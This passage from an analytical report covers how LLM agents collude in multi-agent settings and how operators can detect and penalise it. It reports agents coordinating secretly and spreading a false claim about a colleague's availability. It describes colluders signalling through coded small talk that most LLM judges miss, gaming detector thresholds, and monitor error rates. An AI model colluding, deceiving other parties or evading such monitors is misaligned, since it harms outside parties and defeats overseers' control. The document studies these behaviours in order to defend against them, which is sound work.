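In its main experiment, *Colosseum* tested whether agents start to collude when given only the opportunity. Two randomly chosen agents received a private channel. Their instructions were the same as in a control group without the channel, and nothing hinted that they should use it against the others. In another condition, the researchers told the pair to maximize their joint reward. A language-model judge, GPT-5.4, rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers tested 19 models and compared each with its own control group.

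| Condition | Models with a rise in coalition advantage | Models with a rise of one point or more in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, no prompt to collude | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 2 of 19 (10.53%) |
| Private channel, prompt to maximize joint reward | 15 of 19 (78.95%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

*Colosseum* interprets the first row as a sign of hidden collusion, in which agents act together without saying so. But any rise, however small, counts toward the 57.89%. If the private channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about a third of the time.

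The paper's significance tests, in an appendix, are consistent with this. Averaged over the 19 models, the unprompted private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.25) and the judge's score by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71, p = 0.00002). So the channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, but the experiment doesn't show that it changed what they did. This is nearly the opposite of hidden collusion, and the appendix describes the effect as mainly attempted collusion in communication.

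Even "attempted" may be too strong, because the unprompted private message that *Colosseum* gives as an example looks like ordinary teamwork. An agent claims a poster-making task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner pick a different one to avoid duplicates. The private channel also gave the pair an extra place to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication.

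The evidence is somewhat better for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers extended its test from 10 random set-ups to 50 and found that the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30, p = 0.02). They chose this model for the larger test because its effect looked large in the first round, so the estimate is probably too high, and they call the result exploratory.

Some agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct agreed in private to favor each other but didn't follow through, and the pair gained no clear advantage. The researchers tested whether outsiders had taken the best tickets first by letting the colluders move before everyone else. This made little difference, because the colluders passed up better choices that were available. A monitor that punished such a pair for its messages would be punishing a plan that harmed nobody.

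All of these measurements assume that the auditor knows who is in the coalition. Without that knowledge, it would have to calculate the advantage of every possible group. Six agents can form 57 groups of two or more, and some will do better than the rest by luck. The tasks were also limited to a single round of decisions with known rewards, and most of the teams ran on copies of one model.

### Monitors that read messages

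A language-model judge can rate how collusive a conversation looks without knowing the agents' rewards, so it could work on an ordinary negotiation. *Colosseum* tested its judge by having three people rate 36 conversations using the same three sets of questions. The judge agreed with the human consensus fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on attempts to influence or manipulate agents in other channels (0.37 and 0.42). *Colosseum* concludes that the judge does about as well as an individual human because the differences were not statistically significant. However, with 36 conversations, a fairly large difference could go undetected.

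Judges have more trouble when the colluders speak in code. NARCBench, Rose and colleagues' benchmark, includes a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through small talk. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a question meant a bad count, a plain statement meant a neutral one, and an enthusiastic remark meant the partner should bet big. The judges saw the public table talk from 20 games with a colluding pair and 20 without.

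| Judge | Guidance | Collusive games flagged (of 20) | Honest games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Watch for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Watch for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
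| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

With only general guidance, the stronger model flagged every game, so its flags didn't help tell which games involved cheating. It made no errors once it had examples of this kind of cheating, but an operator will rarely have examples of the side deal it's looking for. In the last row, which is the closest to a realistic case, the judge had seen a different kind of collusion, and it caught 11 of 20 games with no false alarms.

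Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can compare that reasoning with what the agent then tells the others. If a car seller mentions a faulty gearbox in its reasoning but tells the buyer the car is trouble-free, the monitor can warn the buyer during the talks. In the three-agent vote, A might mention the payment of 25 in its reasoning. The comparison won't reveal the payment if A leaves it out, and an operator may not have access to the reasoning of another company's agent. A warning helps only an agent that knows how to respond. A buyer warned about the gearbox can walk away, but it may still not know what the car is worth.

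A monitor's task is much easier if it can read the private channel. *Colosseum* tested this with pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents told to collude over software tickets. Another copy of the model read their private messages and posted a notice on the public board whenever it found the pair dividing up tasks. Across 40 random set-ups, each run with and without this audit, the audit reduced average coalition advantage from 3.799 to 0.417 (p = 0.014). Nobody fined the colluders, and the experimenters attribute the drop to the public notice. This is consistent with how C could have defended itself if it had known of B's offer.

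However, this result is weak evidence about false alarms, because the test included only pairs that had been told to collude. The auditor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affected anyone else, so it would have flagged many of the harmless exchanges in the unprompted condition. The result also depends on access to the channel.

The operator can also limit the damage without finding the coalition. In a meeting-scheduling task, colluding agents kept repeating the lie that a colleague was away all week. *Colosseum* compared ordinary runs with runs in which every agent could see an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability. With the record, the number of agents that believed the lie fell from 8 of 40 to 0 of 40, although the colluders sent about as many false messages. A mediator could provide similar records to check claims about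 budgets or delivery dates, but not A's claim to prefer Y, because there is no independent record of A's preferences.

### Probes on the models' activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the model from those numbers. Rose and colleagues record the activations at the end of an agent's public message and train a probe to separate colluding agents from honest ones. The probe learns a weight for each number, and the weighted sum is the agent's suspicion score. This method requires access to every model's activations, which an operator running all the agents would have but a mediator between companies that each bring their own agent normally wouldn't.

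Rose and colleagues trained the probe on the Core part of NARCBench, which has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. Four agents talk in public for three rounds and then vote. In the collusive version, two of them have secret instructions to push a particular option, and they talk in private before the public discussion. Rose and colleagues kept a collusive run only if both colluders voted for that option and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 collusive runs alongside 50 honest ones. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the half-hearted cases that would be hardest to detect.

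A monitor that has four suspicion scores still doesn't know which agents to compare. Four agents form 11 groups of two or more, and ten agents form 1,013. The monitor can take the group that fits the evidence best, or average over all the groups, but Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of signal. They try five:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score of any agent.
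- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- Asymmetry Probe combines that difference with the mean, range and variance of the scores.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of suspicion and classifies all their activations together.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

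Suppose the four scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 1.8. If a heated topic raised everyone's scores to 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, Peak Suspicion would still give 2.1, but Deception Split would fall to 0.1. But Deception Split assumes exactly two colluders, and it would also give about 0.1 if all four agents were part of the deal.

Rose and colleagues report accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher value than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. On committee scenarios from fields absent from the probe's training, the best test scored 1.00 for each of four open models. On the blackjack games, the best test scored 0.99 or 1.00 without any training on blackjack. On six other kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, the best test scored between 0.72 and 0.93,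 depending on the model.

The best test varied by model, and an operator has to choose one before seeing the results. For the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on blackjack, while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. For Qwen3-32B, Deception Split was the best test on the other tasks, at 0.88, while Activation Alignment scored 0.48. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents instead of four, two of them colluding, no test scored above 0.64 on those tasks for Qwen3-32B.

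These scores average over every possible threshold, but a monitor has to pick one. With Llama-3.1-70B, the model that gave the best results, and a 1% limit on false alarms, the best test caught 38% of the collusion in the six other kinds of work. On blackjack, one test caught all of it. Each of these sets has only 20 to 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit means setting the threshold above the scores of nearly all of them. The true rate of false alarms could be well above 1%.

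It's also unclear whether the probe detects an agreement or just an instruction to deceive. Colluders and honest agents receive the same prompt before the final vote, but the colluders' earlier standing instructions tell them to deceive the committee. Rose and colleagues checked for a fault in their method by training a probe to separate honest agents from other honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But honest agents all have honest instructions, so this check can't show which of the two the main probe detects. The honest committees in NARCBench also have no private conversation. Mohsin and Rahman's test, with groups that coordinate privately for honest reasons, is closer to what a monitor of real negotiations would need.

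Rose and colleagues therefore tried the probes where nobody had told the agents to collude. Two agents checked each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug cut their messages short, so neither could send enough for a proper check. They sometimes approved the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Three of the five tests did no better than guessing, and the best, Sorted Concatenation, scored 0.73.

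In only 2 of those 229 episodes did the agents state the coordination in the transcript, according to a language-model judge. This isn't a reliable estimate of how often side deals leave a trace, because an episode counted as collusive if at least one agent approved work it couldn't check. Rose and colleagues say they don't know whether the agents colluded or just used poor judgment. If most of them were careless, most of the episodes contained no agreement to write down, and a monitor that read the messages and found nothing was right.

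### How many flags are right

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 sessions, 50 of which contain a side deal. It flags half of the sessions with a deal and 5% of the others, so 25 flags are correct and about 48 are false. Only about a third of the flags are correct, because honest sessions outnumber dishonest ones 19 to 1.

The detection rates from NARCBench can go into the same calculation. They come from blackjack games and simulated office work, not negotiations, so the results only show how much the error rates matter.

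| Monitor | Side deals flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed monitor | 50% | 5% | 25 | 47 or 48 | 34% |
| Best probe test on the six other kinds of work | 38% | 1% | 19 | 9 or 10 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a description of the threat | 95% | 45% | 47 or 48 | 427 or 428 | 10% |

The judge that catches nearly every deal raises the least reliable flags. The judge that had seen examples of committee collusion raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 20 honest games. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at which only about one flag in six would be right.

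A second monitor can help if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it has the same error rates as the assumed monitor and examines only the 72 or 73 flagged sessions. It would flag 12 or 13 of the real deals again, but only two or three of the honest sessions, so about 84% of the twice-flagged sessions would contain a deal. But requiring both flags would catch only a quarter of all deals. The errors are also unlikely to be independent if both monitors read the same record, because A's switch will look odd to both even if B honestly persuaded A.

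The operator could instead collect evidence over several sessions. With the rates assumed earlier, each unexplained switch by A multiplies the odds of a side deal by nine, and each vote in line with its stated preference divides them by nine. Rose and colleagues describe a stopping rule in which the monitor keeps a running product of these factors, starting at 1, and flags A if the product ever reaches 100. The chance of ever flagging an honest agent is then at most 1%, however long the monitor keeps checking. If the monitor repeated an ordinary test after every session, it would eventually flag almost any agent.

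Under this rule, A would have to switch three more times than it stays consistent, because two extra switches bring the product only to 81. Agents that meet only once would never produce enough evidence. The rule assumes that A and B either have a standing deal or never make one, and the 1% holds only if honest agents switch 10% of the time. Rose and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

A flag that is right a third of the time is a good reason to investigate further. The monitor can ask A to explain its vote and check the explanation against the record, or compare A's conduct in other sessions. The operator can hold back any payment that depends on the result. If the operator fined every flagged agent, about two thirds of the fined sessions would be honest, which would also weaken the incentive to stay honest. A fine should rest on evidence that is hard to explain innocently, such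 as a record of the payment or a message setting out the deal's terms.

The mediator can also act before the result becomes final. In the three-agent vote, it could announce that A changed sides without a recorded concession, then reopen the bidding. C would learn that A's vote might be for sale and could make a counteroffer. If B had really persuaded A, the group would lose some time and A would have to explain itself. A might also collect a payment from C that it hadn't sought, so the mediator shouldn't reopen the bidding after every odd vote.

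## Setting the penalty

A and B can expect most of their side deals to go unpunished, since a monitor will rarely find proof as good as a recorded payment. The penalty has to be large enough to make up for that, so its size depends on their joint gain, the chance of punishment and the number of sessions in which a single deal benefits them. The agents must also be able to pay it, which may be the harder problem.

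### Becker's rule with wrongful fines

The usual starting point is a rule from Gary Becker's 1968 article on the economics of crime. If offenders gain G and pay a fine F with probability p, the offence doesn't pay on average when

pF ≥ G.

The joint gain of A and B is 30. Suppose the monitor examines half of all sessions with the detector assumed earlier, which flags 50% of side deals and 5% of honest pairs, and the operator fines every flagged pair. The probability that a side deal is fined is then p = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the combined fine has to be at least 30 / 0.25 = 120.

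But this operator also fines honest pairs, with probability q = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. An honest pair can expect to lose qF, while a pair with a side deal can expect to end up with G − pF. Honesty is at least as good if −qF ≥ G − pF, which simplifies to

(p − q)F ≥ G.

The fine now has to be at least 30/0.225 = 133.3. That is 13.3 more than before, because A and B can now be fined even if they stay honest.

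As an illustration, the table applies the same formula to the detection rates from the previous section, again with half of the sessions examined.

| Detector | p | q | Smallest combined fine | Average loss of an honest pair per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector (50% and 5%) | 0.25 | 0.025 | 133.3 | 3.3 |
| Best probe test on the six other kinds of work (38% and 1%) | 0.19 | 0.005 | 162.2 | 0.8 |
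| Claude Sonnet 5 with a description of the threat (95% and 45%) | 0.475 | 0.225 | 120 | 27 |

The detector that allows the smallest fine also does honest agents the most harm. With Claude Sonnet 5, an honest A and B would lose 27 per session on average, almost half of the 60 they earn together when X wins, so they might well prefer not to negotiate.

At the smallest sufficient fine, an honest pair's average loss is G/(p/q − 1), so it depends on the ratio of p to q and not on how many sessions the monitor examines. If the monitor examines twice as many, the fine can be half as large, but honest pairs pay it twice as often. Only better evidence, which raises p/q, reduces their loss. Suppose the operator investigates each flag before fining anyone, and confirms 60% of the correct flags and 4% of the wrong ones. Then p falls to 0.15 and q to 0.001. The fine must rise to about 201, but an honest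 pair loses an average of only 0.2 per session.

A single value of p can also mislead, because some side deals are easier to find than others. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of software agents, uses a different detection probability for each kind of attack and each level of checking when it sets the agents' minimum stake. For agents that manipulate timing, the probability ranges from about zero to more than 0.90. In the three-agent vote, A could avoid a visible change of sides by saying nothing before it votes. If the detector caught only 20% of such silent deals, p would be 0.10 and the fine would have to be 400. If an operator sets the fine for the average deal, agents will still make the deals that are hardest to detect.

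### Why the combined fine decides

The formula contains only the combined fine because A and B can split it as they like, just as they split the gain. Suppose the operator fines only A, whose vote is the evidence, and sets the fine at 100. The deal raises A's expected fine by 22.5, so the lowest price A will accept rises from 10 to 32.5. B would pay up to 40, so the deal still goes ahead.

At a penalty of 133.3, A's lowest price rises to 40, the most B will pay, so there is no gain left to share. If the operator charges the 133.3 to B instead, the most B will pay falls from 40 to 10, which is A's original minimum. If each pays half, A's lowest price and the most B will pay are both 25. The deal stops being worthwhile at the same total penalty in all three cases.

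This no longer holds if the members can't adjust the payment. Suppose 25 is the only sum B can pay without attracting attention. A and B then gain 15 each, and the operator has to deter only one of them. A fine of 66.7 on A alone is enough. The operator also has to deter only one of them if A and B can't pay each other at all and trade votes on two questions instead, because the deal fails as soon as either expects to lose by it.

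Setting fines on that basis would be risky, because agents that can't pay each other money may find something else to offer, such as a vote in a later session. The combined fine is safer. The formula also assumes that agents treat a 25% chance of losing 120 as equivalent to a certain loss of 30. A smaller fine would deter more cautious agents, but an operator may not know how a given language model responds to such risks.

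### A deal that keeps paying

Becker's rule covers an offence that produces a gain only once, but A and B might agree to support each other in every future session. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the penalty needed when a single act keeps producing gains.

Their paper is about encrypted transaction queues on blockchains. Users encrypt their trades so nobody can see them and trade ahead, and a committee decrypts each batch only after fixing the order of its trades. Any large enough group of committee members can decrypt a batch early and sell that ability to an outside trader. If the committee keeps the same key for a long time, one sale exposes all later batches too.

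Let S be a coalition that could make such a sale, and vᵣ(S) what it can earn from round r. Let Rₜ(S) be the set of rounds that a sale in round t opens up, and δ the discount factor, so that a gain of 1 in the next round is worth δ now. The value of a sale in round t is then

Λₜ(S) = the sum of δ^(r − t) × vᵣ(S) over all rounds r in Rₜ(S).

If κ(S) is the expected penalty for the sale, which the coalition bears once, the theorem states that the coalition is deterred if and only if

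κ(S) ≥ Λₜ(S) for every round t.

The proof assumes that a sale is public and ends the sellers' role in the committee. A coalition can therefore sell only once, and its only choice is when. A sale in round t earns Λₜ(S) − κ(S). If the penalty κ(S) is at least Λₜ(S) in every round, no sale is profitable. If it is smaller in some round, the coalition can behave honestly until that round and then sell at a profit. Becker's rule is the special case in which a sale affects only the round in which it occurs.

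Lin and colleagues give an example with made-up figures, in which each period is worth $50,000 and δ is 0.95. The expected penalty must be $1,000,000 if the key works forever, about $185,500 if the committee changes it every four periods, and $50,000 if the committee changes it every period. Shortening the life of what the coalition sells can therefore deter a side deal as well as a much larger penalty would.

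The same reasoning gives a rough guide for side deals. Suppose A and B's agreement is worth 30 in each of ten sessions, without discounting. If the operator punishes only the making of the agreement, the expected penalty has to be 300. If it punishes every use, an expected penalty of 30 per session is enough. With the detector from the first example, where p − q is 0.225, the first policy needs a single fine of 1,333 and the second needs a fine of 133.3 each time the monitor catches them.

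The comparison isn't exact, because a side deal is secret and its members stay in the negotiation. The fine needed also depends on whether a conviction ends the deal. Leaving wrongful fines aside, suppose the monitor has a 25% chance of catching A and B in each session and the operator fines them only the first time. The chance of catching them at least once in ten sessions is about 94%. If the deal continues after the fine, the fine has to be about 318 to outweigh ten sessions of gains. If the deal ends with the first conviction, 120 is enough, as in a single session, because A and B face the same gain and the same risk of a fine in each session until they are caught. An operator that collects a fine should therefore also make sure the deal has ended.

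### The cheapest deposits

The operator can require a deposit from every agent before the negotiation and keep it if the agent takes part in a side deal. Lin and colleagues show how to find the smallest total deposit that deters every coalition. If dᵢ is the deposit of agent i, measured as the loss it can expect from colluding, the operator solves a linear program:

minimize the sum of all dᵢ, subject to dᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every coalition S, the sum of dᵢ over its members ≥ the largest Λₜ(S).

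In the three-agent vote, only A and B can gain from a side deal, because X already gives each of the other two pairs the most it can get together. The deposits therefore only need to meet one constraint, which is that A and B's have a combined expected value of at least 30. With p − q at 0.225, A and B must deposit a total of at least 133.3, and C doesn't need to deposit anything.

That solution requires the operator to know the agents' values. If it knows only that some pair might gain 30, each pair must have 133.3 on deposit, and the smallest total deposit that achieves this is 200, or 66.7 from each agent. A computer can easily solve the program even for the 1,013 coalitions that ten agents can form, but someone has to estimate how much each coalition could gain. Lin and colleagues point out that upper bounds on the gains are enough. If a bound is too high, agents have to deposit more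 than necessary.

If all agents post the same deposit, its size depends on the coalition with the largest gain per member. Suppose two colluders could gain 30 in total, or 15 each, and four could gain 80, or 20 each. Each agent's expected loss from forfeiting the deposit must then be 20, which requires a deposit of 88.9.

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits with ten simulated agents that chose tasks from a shared pool. Each agent paid an "honesty deposit" on joining and lost it if the system manager verified that it had colluded. The scheme paid the forfeited deposits to an agent that reported the others, which a later section covers. Liu and colleagues calculate that each deposit must equal half the total profit from all tasks to guarantee that reporting pays better than colluding. With 1,000 tasks that pay 100 each, that could be as much as 50,000, but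 the main simulations used deposits of 1,000.

When Liu and colleagues removed the reward for reporting but kept the deposits, collusion increased. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the collusion rate began rising again once the deposit went above 3,000, and it was 53% at 4,000. They conclude that penalties alone can't sustain deterrence. That is a lot to infer from one model, especially since a larger deposit makes collusion strictly less attractive to an agent that weighs its expected losses. With no deposits, all three models colluded every time, but the deposits fund the reward, so this version removed both and doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The agents were also doing tasks rather than negotiating.

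### Voided agreements, exclusion and reputation

If the result of the vote isn't yet irreversible, the operator can cancel it when the monitor proves a side deal. Voiding alone doesn't deter A and B, who keep their gain of 30 in the 75% of cases in which the monitor misses the deal. But it reduces the fine needed. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives a condition for supply chains in which detection also reverses the gain. Each of k colluders must then have a stake of more than

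G(1 − p)/(kp).

If p = 0.25 and we ignore wrongful fines, this gives A and B a fine of 45 each, or 90 together, compared with 120 together if they keep the gain after a conviction. Voiding also returns the 60 that C lost, which a fine does only if the operator passes the money on. Voiding works best when the operator can delay the result until the monitor has finished. If the monitor is wrong, voiding does more damage than a fine because it overturns a decision that honest agents reached together.

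In Cochinescu's scheme, companies sign claims about goods, and anyone can prove that two claims contradict each other. A company automatically loses its stake only if the two claims alone show that it is at fault, for example if it states two different origins for the same goods. If two companies contradict each other, the proof is only evidence for someone else to judge. A's statement in favor of X and its vote for Y both come from one agent, but they don't prove fault because agents are allowed to change their minds. Very few side deals would meet this standard of proof.

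Exclusion costs agents their future earnings, so it can deter agents that have no money. A and B together earn 60 in each honest session, so a three-session ban would cost them 180, more than the required fine. But in a group of three, C would have nobody to negotiate with during the ban. Exclusion also has no effect on an agent that was about to leave anyway.

Loss of reputation is a milder form of exclusion, in which other agents or the operator give valuable work to someone else. The operator doesn't have to collect anything, but the penalty's size depends on how much future work the agent expects and on whether others believe the accusation, so it is hard to show in advance that the penalty will exceed the gain from the side deal.

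The cost of a new identity limits how severe a penalty exclusion or loss of reputation can be. If A can rejoin under another name for a fee of 10, a ban can cost it at most 10. Deposits are less vulnerable to this because the operator already holds the old deposit and can require another from anyone who joins.

### Agents that cannot pay

A fine can't take more than the agents have, a limit that economists call limited liability. Suppose A and B have only 50 between them. A fine of 50 deters a gain of 30 only if p − q is at least 0.6. With the detector that flags 50% of side deals and 5% of honest pairs, p − q is only 0.45 even if the monitor examines every session, so the fine would have to be at least 66.7. The operator needs a better detector, another kind of penalty, or a way to reduce what a side deal can earn.

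If only A is poor, the operator can make A and B jointly liable and collect the full penalty from B. This deters them just as well, since they can share costs. But an honest B that is wrongly convicted may have to pay A's share as well as its own.

Deposits ensure that the operator can collect the penalty, but they exclude agents that can't afford to pay up front. A deposit of 66.7 is more than either A or B earns in a session. Honest agents normally get it back, so their main cost is having the money tied up, but a small firm's agent may still have to stay out while a large firm's agent can easily pay. The operator could let agents build up deposits from their earnings, provided that a side deal can't earn much in the early sessions.

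### Who should bear the penalty

Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, which includes staff rotation and signed declarations of independence. They then look for equivalents for AI agents. The human sanctions they describe apply to both companies and individuals. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for coordinating prices. The World Bank barred a construction company in Madagascar from its projects for two years. In an Australian case about prices for building waste, a court fined two companies and their former chief executives, and banned each executive from managing corporations for five years.

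For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues propose three kinds of sanction. The first reduces the agent's reward or score. The second restricts what it can do, for example by closing its communication channels or taking away tools and shared memory. The third restricts its participation, with penalties ranging from a cap on deal value to a permanent ban. As evidence for the first kind, they cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) of pricing programs that learn by trial and error. The simulation penalized a program whenever its price was above the market average, and collusion fell toward zero as the penalty increased.

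Those programs learned from every reward and penalty. A language model whose training is finished doesn't change when somebody deducts money from an account. A fine can influence it only if the fine appears in its instructions or memory, or if someone retrains it. In most cases, the people who deploy the agent are the ones who can respond to a fine.

When each company brings its own agent, the company is the natural party to fine for a side deal. It keeps the gains, and it chooses the model, writes the instructions and can replace an agent that starts to collude. If the company has to pay regardless of intent, it has a reason to test its agent before deploying it. A company that runs both colluding agents would pay the combined fine.

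Idowu and colleagues warn that this can be unfair, because collusion may emerge from the way agents interact without anyone programming it. They also think it is extremely difficult to establish which part of a model or its training led to a collusive result, or whether an agent intended to coordinate or did so by accident. This is a strong objection to fining the developer, who doesn't know about the deal and usually doesn't share in the gains. It matters less for taking an operator's deposit, which requires proof of what the agent did, not why. The case for holding the developer responsible would be stronger if agents built on one model kept making side deals for many different operators.

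Charging the operator also helps when agents change identity. Idowu and colleagues ask how different a modified model has to be before it counts as a new agent, and there is no agreed answer. This doesn't matter if the penalty applies to a company, which owes the same amount whichever model it uses. However, a dishonest company could set up a new subsidiary for each negotiation, and then only a deposit paid in advance would ensure that the penalty could be collected.

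### Sanctions in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* tested sanctions on language-model agents in a simulated market with an automatic detector. Each round, two firms chose how much to produce of the same two products. They couldn't message each other, but each saw the other's effect on the market. Earlier research found that language-model firms in such a market tend to divide it, with each taking over one product. The penalties therefore applied to tacit coordination rather than side deals.

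The researchers used three models in six pairings and ran each pairing 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rules against collusion. In the second, the firms' written instructions prohibited colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a program enforced sanctions and told both firms their current status each round.

The sanctions escalated from a warning to a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then to a temporary suspension from the market. Firms that stopped dividing the market for two rounds could earn a credit toward a lower fine. The researchers state Becker's rule as their aim, but they chose the settings after piloting several candidates instead of calculating the fines from the rule.

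The researchers graded each run on a scale from 0 to 4, called the collusion tier, using two measures. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 0.82 if they split it 90 to 10. Specialization is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. The researchers compared each measure with its competitive level, which is the level economic theory predicts for firms that compete independently. A run was tier 0 if neither measure was above its competitive level, and tier 1 if at least one was slightly above. It was tier 4, or severe, if specialization was more than 150% above its competitive level, if concentration was more than 80% above, or if specialization was more than 100% above and concentration more than 50% above.

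| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.100 | 3.022 | 1.822 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference, and when two firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the mean tier was higher with it than without any rules (3.60 compared with 2.93). Enforced sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, acting in 81 of the 90 runs. So most firms did something that triggered the detector and then, on average, changed course, rather than avoiding market division from the start for fear of a penalty.

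The experiment can't show how much of the change was due to the fines, because the notices also described what the detector was looking for and advised the firms to "diversify across commodities". No condition included the notices without the fines. The written prohibition had also told the firms not to specialize, so the advice probably doesn't explain the whole change, but a personal warning repeated every round may be more effective than a general rule.

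The detector also used the same two measures that defined the tiers. A firm that kept its figures below the thresholds would have looked less collusive whether or not customers were better off, and the researchers list such gaming as a risk. The experiment does not give a false-positive rate, because it had no group of firms known to be innocent. Both problems would be more serious in a negotiation, where there is usually no competitive level to compare with.

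### Penalties after collusion has begun

Becker's rule is about the decision to make a deal. It's less clear that a penalty will stop agents that already have a habit of colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied this with pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's code. An agent was allowed to accept a piece of work only after seeing its complete log, but the messages between agents were too short to contain one. Each correct verdict earned 10 points, so accepting work without the complete log usually raised an agent's score. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents did this.

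He saved each pair's history after its second collusive round, then continued it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later rounds that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
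| Reward continues, 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents' memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the reward did surprisingly little to stop the collusion. One DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to keep it going.

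The weak effect of the penalty is less surprising. An agent earned 10 points for a correct acceptance and lost 10 to the penalty, so it ended up no worse off than if it had wrongly rejected good work. An agent that was almost sure its partner's work was good therefore had very little to gain from obeying the rule. A penalty several times as large might have worked better. The effect of the audit message is more informative, because the message kept the 10-point penalty and explained what it was for. With the message, GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell from 66% to 19%, while the other two models changed much less.

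Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair, which resembles excluding a single offender. When the reward was removed, the new agents never accepted unverified work, but the agents that stayed still accepted it in 56% to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward remained, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, whether one or both agents were new.

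The most practical remedy was to fix the problem that had led the agents to break the rule. When the agents could send complete logs, they accepted only 2 of the 135 pieces of faulty work that Cahyono planted across the three models.

These agents had a rule they couldn't follow, and Cahyono calls their first acceptances a reasonable adaptation. They weren't bargaining, and they had no outsider like C to exploit. A and B might give up a side deal more readily if its only purpose was to make money. Still, if the operator convicts them of a standing deal, it would be sensible to tell both agents what the fine is for and to clear the deal from their memory. If the operator replaces only A, B may make the same offer to the next agent.

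## How much to monitor and what it costs

The fine of 133.3 assumed that the monitor examines half of all sessions, and left out what those examinations cost. Several parties bear the costs:

- The operator pays for computing and for the staff who review flags, though it can pass this on to the agents as a fee.
- All three agents wait if the operator holds back the result until a review is over.
- Agents with secrets, such as the lowest offer they would accept, lose some confidentiality whenever somebody reads their messages.
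- Honest pairs pay the wrongful fines.
- Agents that give up a lawful coalition because it might look like a side deal lose its gains, and the rest of the group may lose too.

### Trading audits against fines

Let a be the share of sessions that the monitor audits. With the detector that flags 50% of side deals and 5% of honest pairs, the deterrence condition becomes

a × 0.45 × F ≥ 30.

The operator can audit often and fine lightly, or audit rarely and fine heavily. The table assumes that each audit costs 4.

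| Combined fine | Sessions audited | Audit cost per session | Average wrongful fine per session | How often an honest pair pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7 | All | 4.00 | 3.3 | Once in 20 sessions |
| 100 | Two thirds | 2.67 | 3.3 | Once in 30 |
| 133.3 | Half | 2.00 | 3.3 | Once in 40 |
| 1,333 | 5% | 0.20 | 3.3 | Once in 400 |

As before, the audit rate doesn't affect an honest pair's average loss. Only the audit cost changes, so the cheapest policy is to audit rarely and fine heavily. But a fine of 1,333 is about 22 sessions' earnings for A and B, and they may not be able to pay it. If the fine is below 66.7, no audit rate is high enough to deter side deals. An operator that audited every session with a fine of 50 would spend 4 per session and cost honest pairs 2.5 without deterring anyone.

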